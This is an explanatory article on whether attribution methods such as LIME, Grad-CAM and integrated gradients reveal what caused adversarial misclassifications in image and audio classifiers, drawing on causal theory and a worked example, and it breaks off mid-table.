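# Do explanations of adversarial predictions show what caused them?

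## Adversarial inputs, explanation methods and the question about them

Machine-learning models that classify images, sound or text sometimes give a wrong answer after a change to the input that a person would hardly notice. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to cause such an error. Explanation methods, which come from a separate line of research, score the parts of an input by how much each part mattered for one prediction. Some researchers use adversarial examples to test these methods. They alter part of an input, confirm that the prediction changes, and check whether the explanation highlights the altered part.

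Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, ran such a test on a singing-voice detector. The detector is a neural network that takes a short excerpt of music as a spectrogram, a grid of numbers for the energy of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. It outputs a number, and anything above 0.51 counts as "sing". Its error is about 11.5% on songs outside its training data. The researchers altered excerpts in ways designed to sound the same to a human listener but change the detector's answer from "no sing" to "sing" or the reverse. They then ran an explanation method called LIME on the altered excerpts to find which parts of the spectrogram caused the new answer. LIME often failed to identify those parts.

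The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the clean original. A segment is a part of the input that an explanation treats as one unit. In a photograph, it is usually a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and in a text, a word or a passage. Praher and colleagues divide each spectrogram into 20 segments, using five time intervals and four frequency bands. An explainer is a method that assigns importance scores to pixels or segments, and an attribution map is the set of scores it returns for one input.

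### How an attack finds a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a classifier err, and that the same change could also mislead a different network trained on different data. Later definitions place different requirements on the change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires the altered input $\tilde{x}$ to look natural and its distance from the original, $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$, to be very small. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, instead require that a person would give both versions the same label, and they acknowledge that some attacks leave visible traces.

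Most attacks rely on the gradient. For each number in a trained network's input, one can compute a slope, which is how fast the output would rise or fall if that number grew a little. The gradient is the list of these slopes. An attacker picks a wrong answer, defines a loss that measures how far the model's output is from it, and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. This tells the attacker whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would bring the output closer to the wrong answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the simplest version, which shifts all pixels at once by the same small amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Other versions take many smaller steps and cap the total change. The attack on the singing-voice detector takes up to 1,000 steps and adds a penalty on the size of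 the perturbation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small shifts can change a prediction mainly because of the linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Moving every $x_i$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $w_i$ raises the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, and this sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 inputs. If this account is right, it is a problem for explanations that point to one part of the input, because the effect of a perturbation may be spread thinly across all of it.

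### What each explainer computes

*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) distinguishes explanation methods that use gradients from those that only run the model on changed copies of the input and compare outputs. Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network, but they score every pixel in one or a few passes. Methods that change the input work on any model but need many runs.

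The simplest gradient method uses the gradient itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the slopes of the class score at that image. The method maps the absolute value of each slope. The map ranks pixels by how little each would need to change to move the score, so it describes the effects of possible further changes. An attacked image has already been changed, and the pixels to which its score is now most sensitive are not necessarily the ones whose alteration produced that score.

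*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example of this gap. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns $x$ no importance, even though $f$ rose from 0 to 1 only because $x$ moved from 0 to 2.

Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the signal travels back through the network. Most units in these networks are rectifiers, which pass on a positive value and output zero for a negative one. The ordinary gradient stops at any unit that was off for the image. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal wherever it is negative, meaning that more activity in the unit would lower the score. The resulting pictures are much crisper, though Springenberg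 and colleagues say that the method does not compute a true gradient. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if a path leads from it to the output along which every unit is active and every slope is positive. The map therefore leaves out evidence against a label, so an attack that works partly by removing the evidence against its chosen label could leave little trace there.

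Integrated gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose for the flat-slope problem. It accumulates slopes along a route to the input, where the plain gradient reads them only at the end of the route. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for absence, such as a black image. The score of the $i$-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

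where $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the route and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in $f$. This is no accident: the scores of all inputs always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

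Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". There are several proofs that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. If the baseline is a black image, the scores for an attacked photograph divide up the whole difference in the model's output between the black image and the photograph. If the baseline is the clean original, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero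 for every pixel that the attack left alone, and the scores divide up only the change in output that the attack caused. This second calculation requires the clean original.

Occlusion measures how a classifier's output changes when part of an image is covered, so it doesn't require gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Abhishek and Kamath caution that such results hold for the exact patch and replacement used and may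 not carry over to others. Occlusion can also miss a cause that is present twice, because if either of two patches is enough for the label, covering one at a time does not change the label.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works near the top of an image network and not at its pixels. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM averages the slope of $y^c$ over all positions of a feature map to get one weight for it, $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, where $Z$ is the number of positions. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

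$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a blurry map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, but it differs from class to class. Guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same picture. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of map together to get both detail and class-specificity, then asked 43 online workers which of two objects a map depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with the combined maps and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

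Praher and colleagues tested LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. The user first divides the input into segments, 20 of them in the singing-voice case. LIME then makes many copies of the input and masks a random selection of segments in each. Praher and colleagues made 8,192 copies per excerpt, which covers under 1% of the roughly one million possible selections, and filled the masked segments with the mean value of the spectrogram. The detector then returns its number for each copy.

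LIME next fits a simple formula to these results. Write $z'_j = 1$ if a copy keeps segment $j$ and $z'_j = 0$ if it masks it. The formula predicts the detector's output as $g(z') = b + \sum_j w_j z'_j$, and the fit chooses $b$ and the weights $w_j$ so as to minimise

$$\sum \pi(z')\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 ,$$

where $f(z)$ is what the detector really returned for the copy. The factor $\pi(z')$ is larger for copies that keep most segments, so that the formula fits best close to the original input. The explanation is the list of weights, and a user typically sees only the few segments with the largest ones.

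The weights come with a fidelity score, which is the formula's coefficient of determination, or $R^2$. It is the share of the variation in the detector's outputs across the masked copies that the formula reproduces. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the formula does no better than a constant. Praher and colleagues remark that it is somewhat unclear how to read the values in between.

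When LIME masks a segment of an attacked input, it removes the perturbation together with the music, so the segment's weight measures what the whole segment contributes compared with an average filling. None of the copies LIME makes contains the clean version of any segment, so even an explanation with a perfect fidelity score doesn't show what the attack added and what was there before. LIME also assumes that the presence or absence of segments can explain the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no choice of patches can explain because the tone is everywhere. A small perturbation across the whole input may be a similar case.

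### Faithfulness and plausibility

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on an adversarial image of a cat and a dog. After the attack, the classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the dog's breed, boxer, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the cat and the dog, which the paper describes as robustness to adversarial noise. This shows that some information about the animals survives in the upper layers of the network. But it doesn't explain the prediction, because a map for "tiger cat" doesn't show what made the classifier predict "airliner". The maps look sensible mainly because a person would also point at the cat.

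Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications and attached to a classifier will produce persuasive reasons, with no guarantee that they are the classifier's. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when its faithfulness has legal consequences.

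Scoring explainers against the parts of an input that people mark as justifying the right answer is unreliable, because the model may not have used those parts. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a language model trained on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item consists of a document, a question and a set of candidate answers. The model reached 65.7% accuracy. When Ju and colleagues replaced every question with an empty string and ran the same model again, it kept its original prediction on 64.0% of the items, and on most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers but only 55.4% of its wrong ones, which suggests that the unchanged predictions were not just guesses.

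No human reader could choose an answer without the question, so any human marking would include it. For a large share of these items, an explainer that highlighted the question would score well against the human marking but misdescribe the model. A blank question is an odd input, and the model may have made some use of the question when it was there, so the experiment shows only that the question was not needed for the answer. That is still enough to rule out human markings as the standard for judging explanations. Ju and colleagues do not dismiss agreement with people altogether. If an explainer was not given human markings and still reproduces them, its output probably reflects something in the model. But disagreement with people does not prove that an explanation is bad.

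*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) finds that the plausibility of explanations and model behaviour can also diverge in image models. Its experiments gave models a misleading shortcut to learn and compared training methods meant to steer them away from it. More plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, nor did better behaviour imply more plausible explanations.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they rely on proxies for faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two accepted measures rank the same pair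 of explanations in opposite order. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that requires the scores to predict what happens under a stated set of interventions and the model to have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. By that standard, gradient methods fail because local slopes do not match the larger changes people have in mind, and masking methods fail because masked inputs are unlike those the model was trained on.

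### The alteration as an answer key

When an attribution map looks wrong, the explanation method may be faulty, the model may rely on something strange, or the test may have produced an input so unnatural that the model's output means little. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem early and could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these cases, so they turned to axioms.

Adversarial examples seem to offer a way to test explanations, because the experimenter made the change and knows where it is. Göpfert and colleagues altered a single blossom in a photograph of flowers so that the classifier labelled the image "wolf spider". The blossom then serves as the correct explanation, and one can measure how much the highlighted pixels overlap with it. The comparison doesn't depend on human opinion about what should matter, and the case is chosen so that such opinion would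 be useless, since a person sees only flowers.

Praher and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim, writing that after perturbing the input until the prediction changed, "we know exactly what in the input caused the erroneous (adversarial) prediction". Later they grant that they do not know which part of a perturbation led to the error, or whether its largest part had the most influence. Göpfert and colleagues add that the network bases its prediction on the entire image, so pixels outside the attacked region can still contribute to both the old label and the new one. The experimenter therefore knows for certain where the input changed, but whether a correct explanation must highlight all of that region and nothing else depends on what one means by the cause of a prediction.

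## Deciding what would count as the cause

An explainer computes some mathematical property of a model, such as a slope or a share of a score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers then label this property with a phrase like "feature importance", and that the label needs its own justification. Calling the property a "cause" claims even more, because on most accounts the outcome would have been different if the cause had been different. But a patch of an attacked photograph could be changed in many ways. It could be restored to its clean content or replaced with plain grey, for example, and the model may respond quite differently to the two. "The cause of the prediction" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which alternative the attacked patch is compared with.

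### The comparison inside a "why" question

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) draws on philosophers who hold that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. One example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. In its scheme, a bee has six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings, and all of these are reasons for the answer "bee". But someone who asks why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly" should be told only about the stinger and the wings, because a fly also has six legs and five eyes.

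Miller distinguishes asking why a program gave one output rather than another for a single input from asking why it gave different outputs for two existing inputs. For the photograph of flowers that an attack turned into a "wolf spider", the question "why wolf spider rather than flower?" can have either sense. If it concerns the attacked photograph alone, any change that would bring back "flower" is a relevant answer, including greying a patch that the attacker never touched. If it compares the attacked photograph with the clean one, the answer has to be a difference between them, a requirement Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To settle the comparison, one therefore has to name the alternative input as well as the alternative class.

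A researcher who greys or blurs patches compares the photograph with a version that has lost some of its content. This comparison suits the different question of why the model gives this class at all. Both questions are legitimate, but they can have different answers for the same image and model.

### Necessary and sufficient segments

Let $x$ be the attacked input and $r$ the reference input, which may be the clean original or a grey image. For any set $S$ of segments, a hybrid has the content of $x$ inside $S$ and of $r$ everywhere else. $S$ is sufficient if the model gives this hybrid the wrong class. $S$ is necessary if the model no longer gives the wrong class to the opposite hybrid, which has $r$ inside $S$ and $x$ everywhere else. A smallest sufficient set has the fewest segments of any sufficient set.

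When the reference is the clean original, a set is sufficient if adding only its part of the perturbation to the clean input produces the error, and necessary if undoing only that part removes the error.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) define such sets for pixels in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They also require the sets to be minimal, meaning that removing any pixel would lose the property. An image may have several minimal sufficient sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not always the smallest. Their reference input comes from a masking function, which can return one fixed colour or the pixels of another image. The definitions therefore allow the clean original as a reference, although their experiments set every masked pixel to zero.

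### Four segments and two rankings

A constructed example shows how much depends on the reference. An image has four segments, A to D. The model's score is the score of the wrong class minus that of the original class, so it is above 0 when the wrong class's score is higher. It equals −3.5 plus one contribution from each segment. Greying a segment sets its contribution to 0.

| Segment | Clean contribution | Added by the attack | Attacked contribution | Fall in score after greying | Fall in score after restoring clean content |
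|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | +2 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total, with the constant | −3 | +4.5 | +1.5 | | |

The clean image scores −3 and gets the original class. The attacked image scores +1.5 and gets the wrong one.

Greying D lowers the attacked score by 2.5, from 1.5 to −1, so the wrong class loses. Greying A or B lowers the score by 1 and greying C lowers it by 0.5, and none of these three changes the label. D ranks first, although the attacker did not touch it. It already resembled the wrong class before the attack, and it is still the largest piece of evidence for that class in the attacked image. LIME with grey filling would return exactly these four drops as its weights, and its fidelity score would be a perfect 1 because the model is a plain sum.

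Restoring clean content ranks the segments differently. Undoing the change in either A or B alone lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, and the original class returns. Undoing the change in C lowers the score only to 1, and D has no change to undo. Restoring A or B lowers the score more than greying it does, because the attack replaced one point of evidence for the original class in each segment with one point for the wrong class. Greying reveals only the effect of the added evidence.

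Suppose we now build up the attack from the clean image. The perturbation in A alone brings the score to −1, and A with C brings it to −0.5, so neither flips the label. A and B together bring it to +1. They are the smallest sufficient set against the clean reference, and each of them is necessary. Against the grey reference, a sufficient set needs D and any two of the others. An overlap score uses neither answer. It compares the explanation with A, B and C, because the attacker altered all three. An explainer that returns A and B therefore scores lower for omitting C, even though the error did not need C.

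Suppose a researcher takes the top two segments of the greying ranking, D and A (A ties with B), and adds the perturbation to the clean image only in those segments. The perturbation does not change D, so the score rises only by A's 2 points, to −1, and the label does not flip. Some of the experiments in the next section score explainers this way, and the explainer would fail here. Its ranking correctly shows which segment contributes most compared with grey, but not what changed the prediction.

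The effect also has to be defined, either as the wrong label or as the whole change in score. A and B explain the wrong label, but they produce a score of only 1, and explaining the full rise of 4.5 requires C as well. The difference can be large in real classifiers. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a ResNet50, a widely used image network, labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough to produce the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, and reproducing the original 0.6 took 82% of the image. They therefore let the user require an explanation to reach a chosen fraction of the original confidence. Overlap with the altered region makes more sense as a test of an explanation when the effect is the whole change in score than when it is the label, but it still gives C, which adds half a point, the same weight as A, which adds two.

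### Actual causation

One could try to choose between these answers with a formal theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, such as the burning of one house, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Courts often use a "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) gives an example in which this test fails. Two fires advance on a house, and the one that arrives first destroys it. The second fire would have burned the house down if the first had not, but most people would still call the first fire the cause.

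Halpern and Pearl describe a situation by a set of variables, together with equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the remaining equations to determine the rest. The definition then asks whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause under some suitable contingency, for example if firefighters had reached the house before the second fire did. The difficulty is to say which contingencies are suitable, and the definition has gone through several versions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a simple rule: other variables may be held fixed, but only at the values that they actually had. Let $M$ be the model, $u$ the background circumstances and $\varphi$ the outcome. A group of variables $X$ with actual values $\vec{x}$ is a cause of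 $\varphi$ under three conditions:

- $X=\vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ both really occurred.
- For some alternative values $\vec{x}'$ and some other variables $W$, held at their actual values $\vec{w}$, the outcome would have been absent: $(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow \vec{x}',\,W\leftarrow \vec{w}]\,\neg\varphi$.
- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

When $X$ contains several variables, each of them is part of a cause.

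Halpern and Pearl insist that whether something counts as a cause depends on the model, and that whoever builds the model decides which variables to include. A model of a forest fire usually has no variable for oxygen, so oxygen cannot be a cause in that model. Someone who studies fires on Mount Everest might well include one.

Which of the four segments count as causes also depends on the model. If each segment can be either clean or attacked, A and B are each a cause of the wrong label, and C is not part of any cause. D has only one possible value in this model, so, like the missing oxygen variable, it is not a candidate. If each segment can instead be either attacked or grey, D is a cause, and so is every pair drawn from A, B and C, which makes every segment at least part of a cause. (Greying A and C, for instance, brings the score to exactly 0, and the wrong label requires a score above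 0.) The definition identifies the causes clearly within each model but provides no reason to prefer one model to the other.

Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply this theory in *Explaining Image Classifiers*. Their basic model has a variable for each pixel and one for the output, and no pixel influences another, so the but-for test on sets of pixels is enough without holding other pixels fixed. They suspect that pixels in real images may have causal connections that current explainers ignore. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that neighbouring pixels are correlated but causally independent, since covering one does not change the next. This seems right for attacked images, because the attacker sets each pixel directly. The fuller definition matters more for causes inside a network, where the activity of one layer determines that of the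 next.

In this theory, an explanation is also different from a cause. It has to be sufficient for the outcome, and not only in the actual case but across a stated range of contexts, such as all partial coverings of the image. Chockler and colleagues use a version with a single context. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's label when everything else is masked. They prove that finding such a set exactly is intractable, so their tool, ReX, approximates it:

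1. It splits the image into four rectangles and has the classifier label the combinations.
2. It gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that one must mask before masking this one changes the label.
3. It splits the responsible rectangles again and repeats the procedure, then averages the results over a number of random starting divisions.
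4. It adds pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The resulting explanations cover 3% to 5% of the image on average. The search relies on decisive pixels lying inside decisive rectangles. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail, "especially in the case of adversarial images", though they did not see this in practice. With a fixed masking value, ReX would also explain why the classifier gives an attacked image the wrong class, not why the classification changed from that of the clean original.

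In real classifiers, more of the evidence does not always produce more of the effect. Kelly and Chockler take a photograph of a ladybug and find a set of pixels that is sufficient for the label "ladybug". When they add at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph, the label becomes "eft", a young newt. The whole photograph is again labelled "ladybug". By analogy, one part of a perturbation might produce the error on its own, fail to produce it when a second part is added, and produce it again once the perturbation is complete. Kelly and Chockler also prove that when a classifier is monotonic, meaning that adding more of the image to a sufficient set never changes the label, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. Without monotonicity, this is not guaranteed, so a researcher who adds parts of an attack to the clean image and another who removes parts from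 the attacked image could correctly blame entirely different parts.

### Causes that duplicate each other

The attack in the example so far needs the perturbations in both A and B. An attack can also succeed with either one alone. Suppose that the clean score is −3 and that perturbing A, B or both raises it by 4, so the attacked score is +1. Restoring either segment alone leaves the score at +1, because the other is still perturbed. Restoring one segment at a time would therefore make both seem irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues make this point with an OR function, whose output is on if at least one of two inputs is on. When both are on, an evaluation that removes features one after another will wrongly score the first one removed as useless.

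Here A and B are each sufficient, and only the pair is necessary. In the four-segment example it was the other way round. Halpern and Pearl discuss both patterns in a story about two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. In one version either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other both are needed. Their definition counts each match as a cause in both versions. Under Halpern's modified definition, each match is a cause by itself only when both are needed. When either is enough, the cause is the pair, and each match is part of it. Halpern considers this distinction between the two situations arguably an advantage.

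Unlike a cause in this sense, an explanation can consist of just one of the duplicates. Chockler and Halpern imagine an election with three voters in which a single vote is enough to win. They count each vote for the winner as an explanation of the result by itself, and reject an earlier definition that would accept only all three votes together. They expect the same of images, where a classifier might recognise a cat by its ears and nose, or equally by its tail and hind paws. Chockler and colleagues found such a case in a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", and so was the front tyre together with a very small piece of the rear one.

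If an attack contains duplicates and an explainer highlights one of them, the highlighted region is sufficient for the error. But the explainer's overlap score will be poor, and restoring that region will not bring back the original prediction. The problem gets worse with more copies, as when an attacker injects five passages with the same effect into a language model's input.

Averaging over combinations of segments is a partial remedy. A segment's Shapley value is the change in score from adding it, averaged over all orders in which the segments could be added. In the duplicate case, A raises the score by 4 if it comes before B and by 0 if it comes after, and the same is true of B, so both get credit, with a value of 2 each. In the earlier example without the perturbation in C, A and B each raise the score by 2 independently, so their Shapley values are also 2. The clean and attacked scores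 are −3 and +1 in both cases. But undoing a single alteration repairs the prediction in the independent case, where the score falls to −1, and not in the duplicate case, where it stays at +1. Because the Shapley values are identical, a user cannot tell from them which case holds.

### From "the attacker changed it" to "it is the cause"

Göpfert and colleagues describe the regions they attacked as "by design" the cause of the wrong classifications. This reasoning is sound for the perturbation as a whole. Adding all of it to the clean input changes the prediction, and removing all of it changes the prediction back. Compared with the clean original, the whole perturbation is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the error, provided that the model always gives the same output for the same input. This follows from how the experimenter made the example, so no explainer's output could be evidence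 against it.

The guarantee does not extend to the parts of the perturbation. The attack altered segment C, but the label would have been wrong without that change. The construction also does not ensure that every part of a perturbation helps the attacker. If the attack had changed C by −0.5 instead of +0.5, the total would be +0.5 and the label would still be wrong, but restoring C to its clean state would strengthen the wrong class. An explanation that left out C would still get a lower overlap score.

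Göpfert and colleagues confine the attack to a single region, which helps with this. If the explainer treats exactly that region as one segment, the guarantee for the whole perturbation also applies to that segment. It does not establish which pixels within the region mattered.

Confining the attack to part of the image does not remove the influence of the content that the attacker left alone. With D greyed out, the same perturbation in A, B and C reaches only −1 and the attack fails, so its success depended on D, which it did not alter. Göpfert and colleagues hope that understanding better how labels relate to one another will allow test cases in which pixels outside the attacked region contribute less.

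*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) assigns credit to regions of the attack instead of regions of the image. It divides the image into a grid and runs the attack many times, each time allowing changes only in selected cells and recording the size of the resulting perturbation. A cell's score is its Shapley value, which is the average change in perturbation size when that cell becomes available. The score indicates where access to a cell lets an attacker use a smaller perturbation. But because it is based on a comparison of many possible attacks, it does not identify which part of a given perturbation caused a given error.

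### Whether an error calls for the clean comparison

A defender of using the altered region as an answer key can reply that this argument gives D too much weight. Someone who sees a flower labelled "wolf spider" wants to know what went wrong, not everything that supported the label. Miller recounts an example from Hesslow, who wrote on how people select causes. A barn catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The oxygen in the air and the dryness of the hay were also causes, but the cigarette is the explanation, because other barns contain oxygen and dry hay and do not burn. Hesslow's two conditions are that the other barns would have burned if they had had the cause, and that this barn would not have burned without it.

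If the clean original takes the place of the other barns, these conditions amount to sufficiency and necessity relative to the clean image. The perturbation in A and B together meets both. On this view D is like the oxygen, which isn't sufficient, because the clean image also contains D and gets the right label.

Work on normality offers some support. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a theory of defaults to the definition of causation to fix cases where the definition clashed with people's judgements. In a later version, which Halpern developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an alternative situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A clean photograph is surely at least as normal as an attacked one, but a photograph with a grey square in it arguably is not. If it is not, greying D would not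 show that D was a cause.

The reply convincingly describes what people want from an explanation of an error. It does not justify every use of the answer key, because most explainers get only the attacked input and a grey or average filling, not the clean original. A person who meets an attacked image in practice has nothing more to give them. A low overlap score then shows that the explainer's output is a poor guide to what the attacker changed, but not that it misdescribes the model.

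What counts as normal is also not fully settled. Hesslow compared the burning barn with other barns, not with the same barn an hour earlier. Suppose that typical images of the original class match the clean one in A, B and C, but that their fourth segment contributes 0. These images score −5.5, and the full perturbation would raise their score only to −1. The smallest set of differences from those images that produces the error is A, B and D, with a score of +1. D is then part of the cause again, and it may be the most useful part for an engineer who wants to know why this image was so easy to attack.

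To find out what the attack changed, the experimenter can give the explainer the clean original as the reference. LIME, for instance, could fill masked segments with clean content instead of an average. In the four-segment example, its weights would then be 2, 2, 0.5 and 0, with A and B ranked highest, and adding the perturbation in those two segments would flip the label.

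## Attacking known segments and checking whether the explanation finds them

Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 tested explainers on attacked inputs without giving them the clean originals. The image networks they used date from 2017 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the test remain.

### One attacked region in a photograph

Göpfert and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. They used 112 of their own photographs to ensure that the network had not trained on them. An algorithm divided each photograph into regions by colour, and they attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The target label was always "wolf spider". After discarding failed attempts, they had 608 adversarial examples, more than five per photograph on average. The correct region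 differed between copies of the same photograph, so an explainer could not score well by always highlighting the most conspicuous object.

The study compared the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LIME. LIME ranks superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and its top $n$ superpixels served as the highlighted region $P$, with $n$ running from 1 to 20. For the two gradient methods, $P$ consisted of the same number of pixels, namely those with the largest scores. The overlap score is the Jaccard index of $P$ and the attacked region $C$:

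$$J(P,C) = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|}$$

This is the number of pixels that lie in both regions divided by the number that lie in at least one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A highlighted region that contains all of $C$ but is twice as large scores 0.5, and so does one that covers exactly half of $C$ and nothing else. Pixels picked at random score very low, about 0.05 if $P$ and $C$ each cover a tenth of the image.

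For each example and each $n$, Göpfert and colleagues ranked the three explainers from 1 (best) to 3. Across 12,160 comparisons, LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. A second measure, the share of all pixels on which $P$ and $C$ agree, gave nearly the same ranks. The researchers concluded that all three methods find a substantial part of the attacked region and do clearly better than random selection.

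Mean ranks show which explainer performed best, but not by how much or whether any of them performed well. An explainer could rank first every time with an index of 0.1. The paper plots the index for only one example, the photograph of flowers. The comparisons also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each example supplies 20 of them and every larger $P$ contains the smaller ones.

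All three explainers also highlighted pixels outside the attacked region, as Göpfert and colleagues had expected, since untouched pixels can still support either label. A low index may therefore reflect what the network really used. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports a similar result for models that control robots from camera images. Its defence scores how much the camera image disagrees with the robot's own sensing of its position, then uses gradients to find the pixels responsible. The resulting map has high values on the adversarial patch and also on the untouched robot, since both strongly affect the score. The defence has to remove the robot's expected outline from the map before treating the rest as suspicious.

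### A singing-voice detector with 20 segments

Praher and colleagues first took excerpts that the detector labelled "no sing" and drew visible shapes on their spectrograms until the label changed to "sing". In the examples they show, LIME's top three segments covered the drawings, and its fidelity scores were relatively high. They point out that an evaluator could have stopped there and concluded that the explanations were trustworthy.

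Praher and colleagues then tested gradient-based attacks meant to be inaudible, some computed on the spectrogram and others on the raw waveform. These attacks could alter every segment, so there was no single region for LIME to find. The researchers therefore divided the perturbation into the same 20 segments that LIME uses and added only the parts in LIME's top three segments to the clean excerpt. The label-flip rate is the share of excerpts whose label then changes. It measures how often the perturbation in those segments is enough to cause the error when added to the clean excerpt.

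They compared LIME with the magnitude ranking, which orders segments by the squared size of the perturbation in them. Computing this ranking requires the clean original. The table gives the label-flip rates for LIME's top three segments, for all segments that LIME weighted positively, and for an equal number of segments from the top of the magnitude ranking.

| Change of label | Attack computed on | LIME's top three | All with positive LIME weight | Same number by magnitude |
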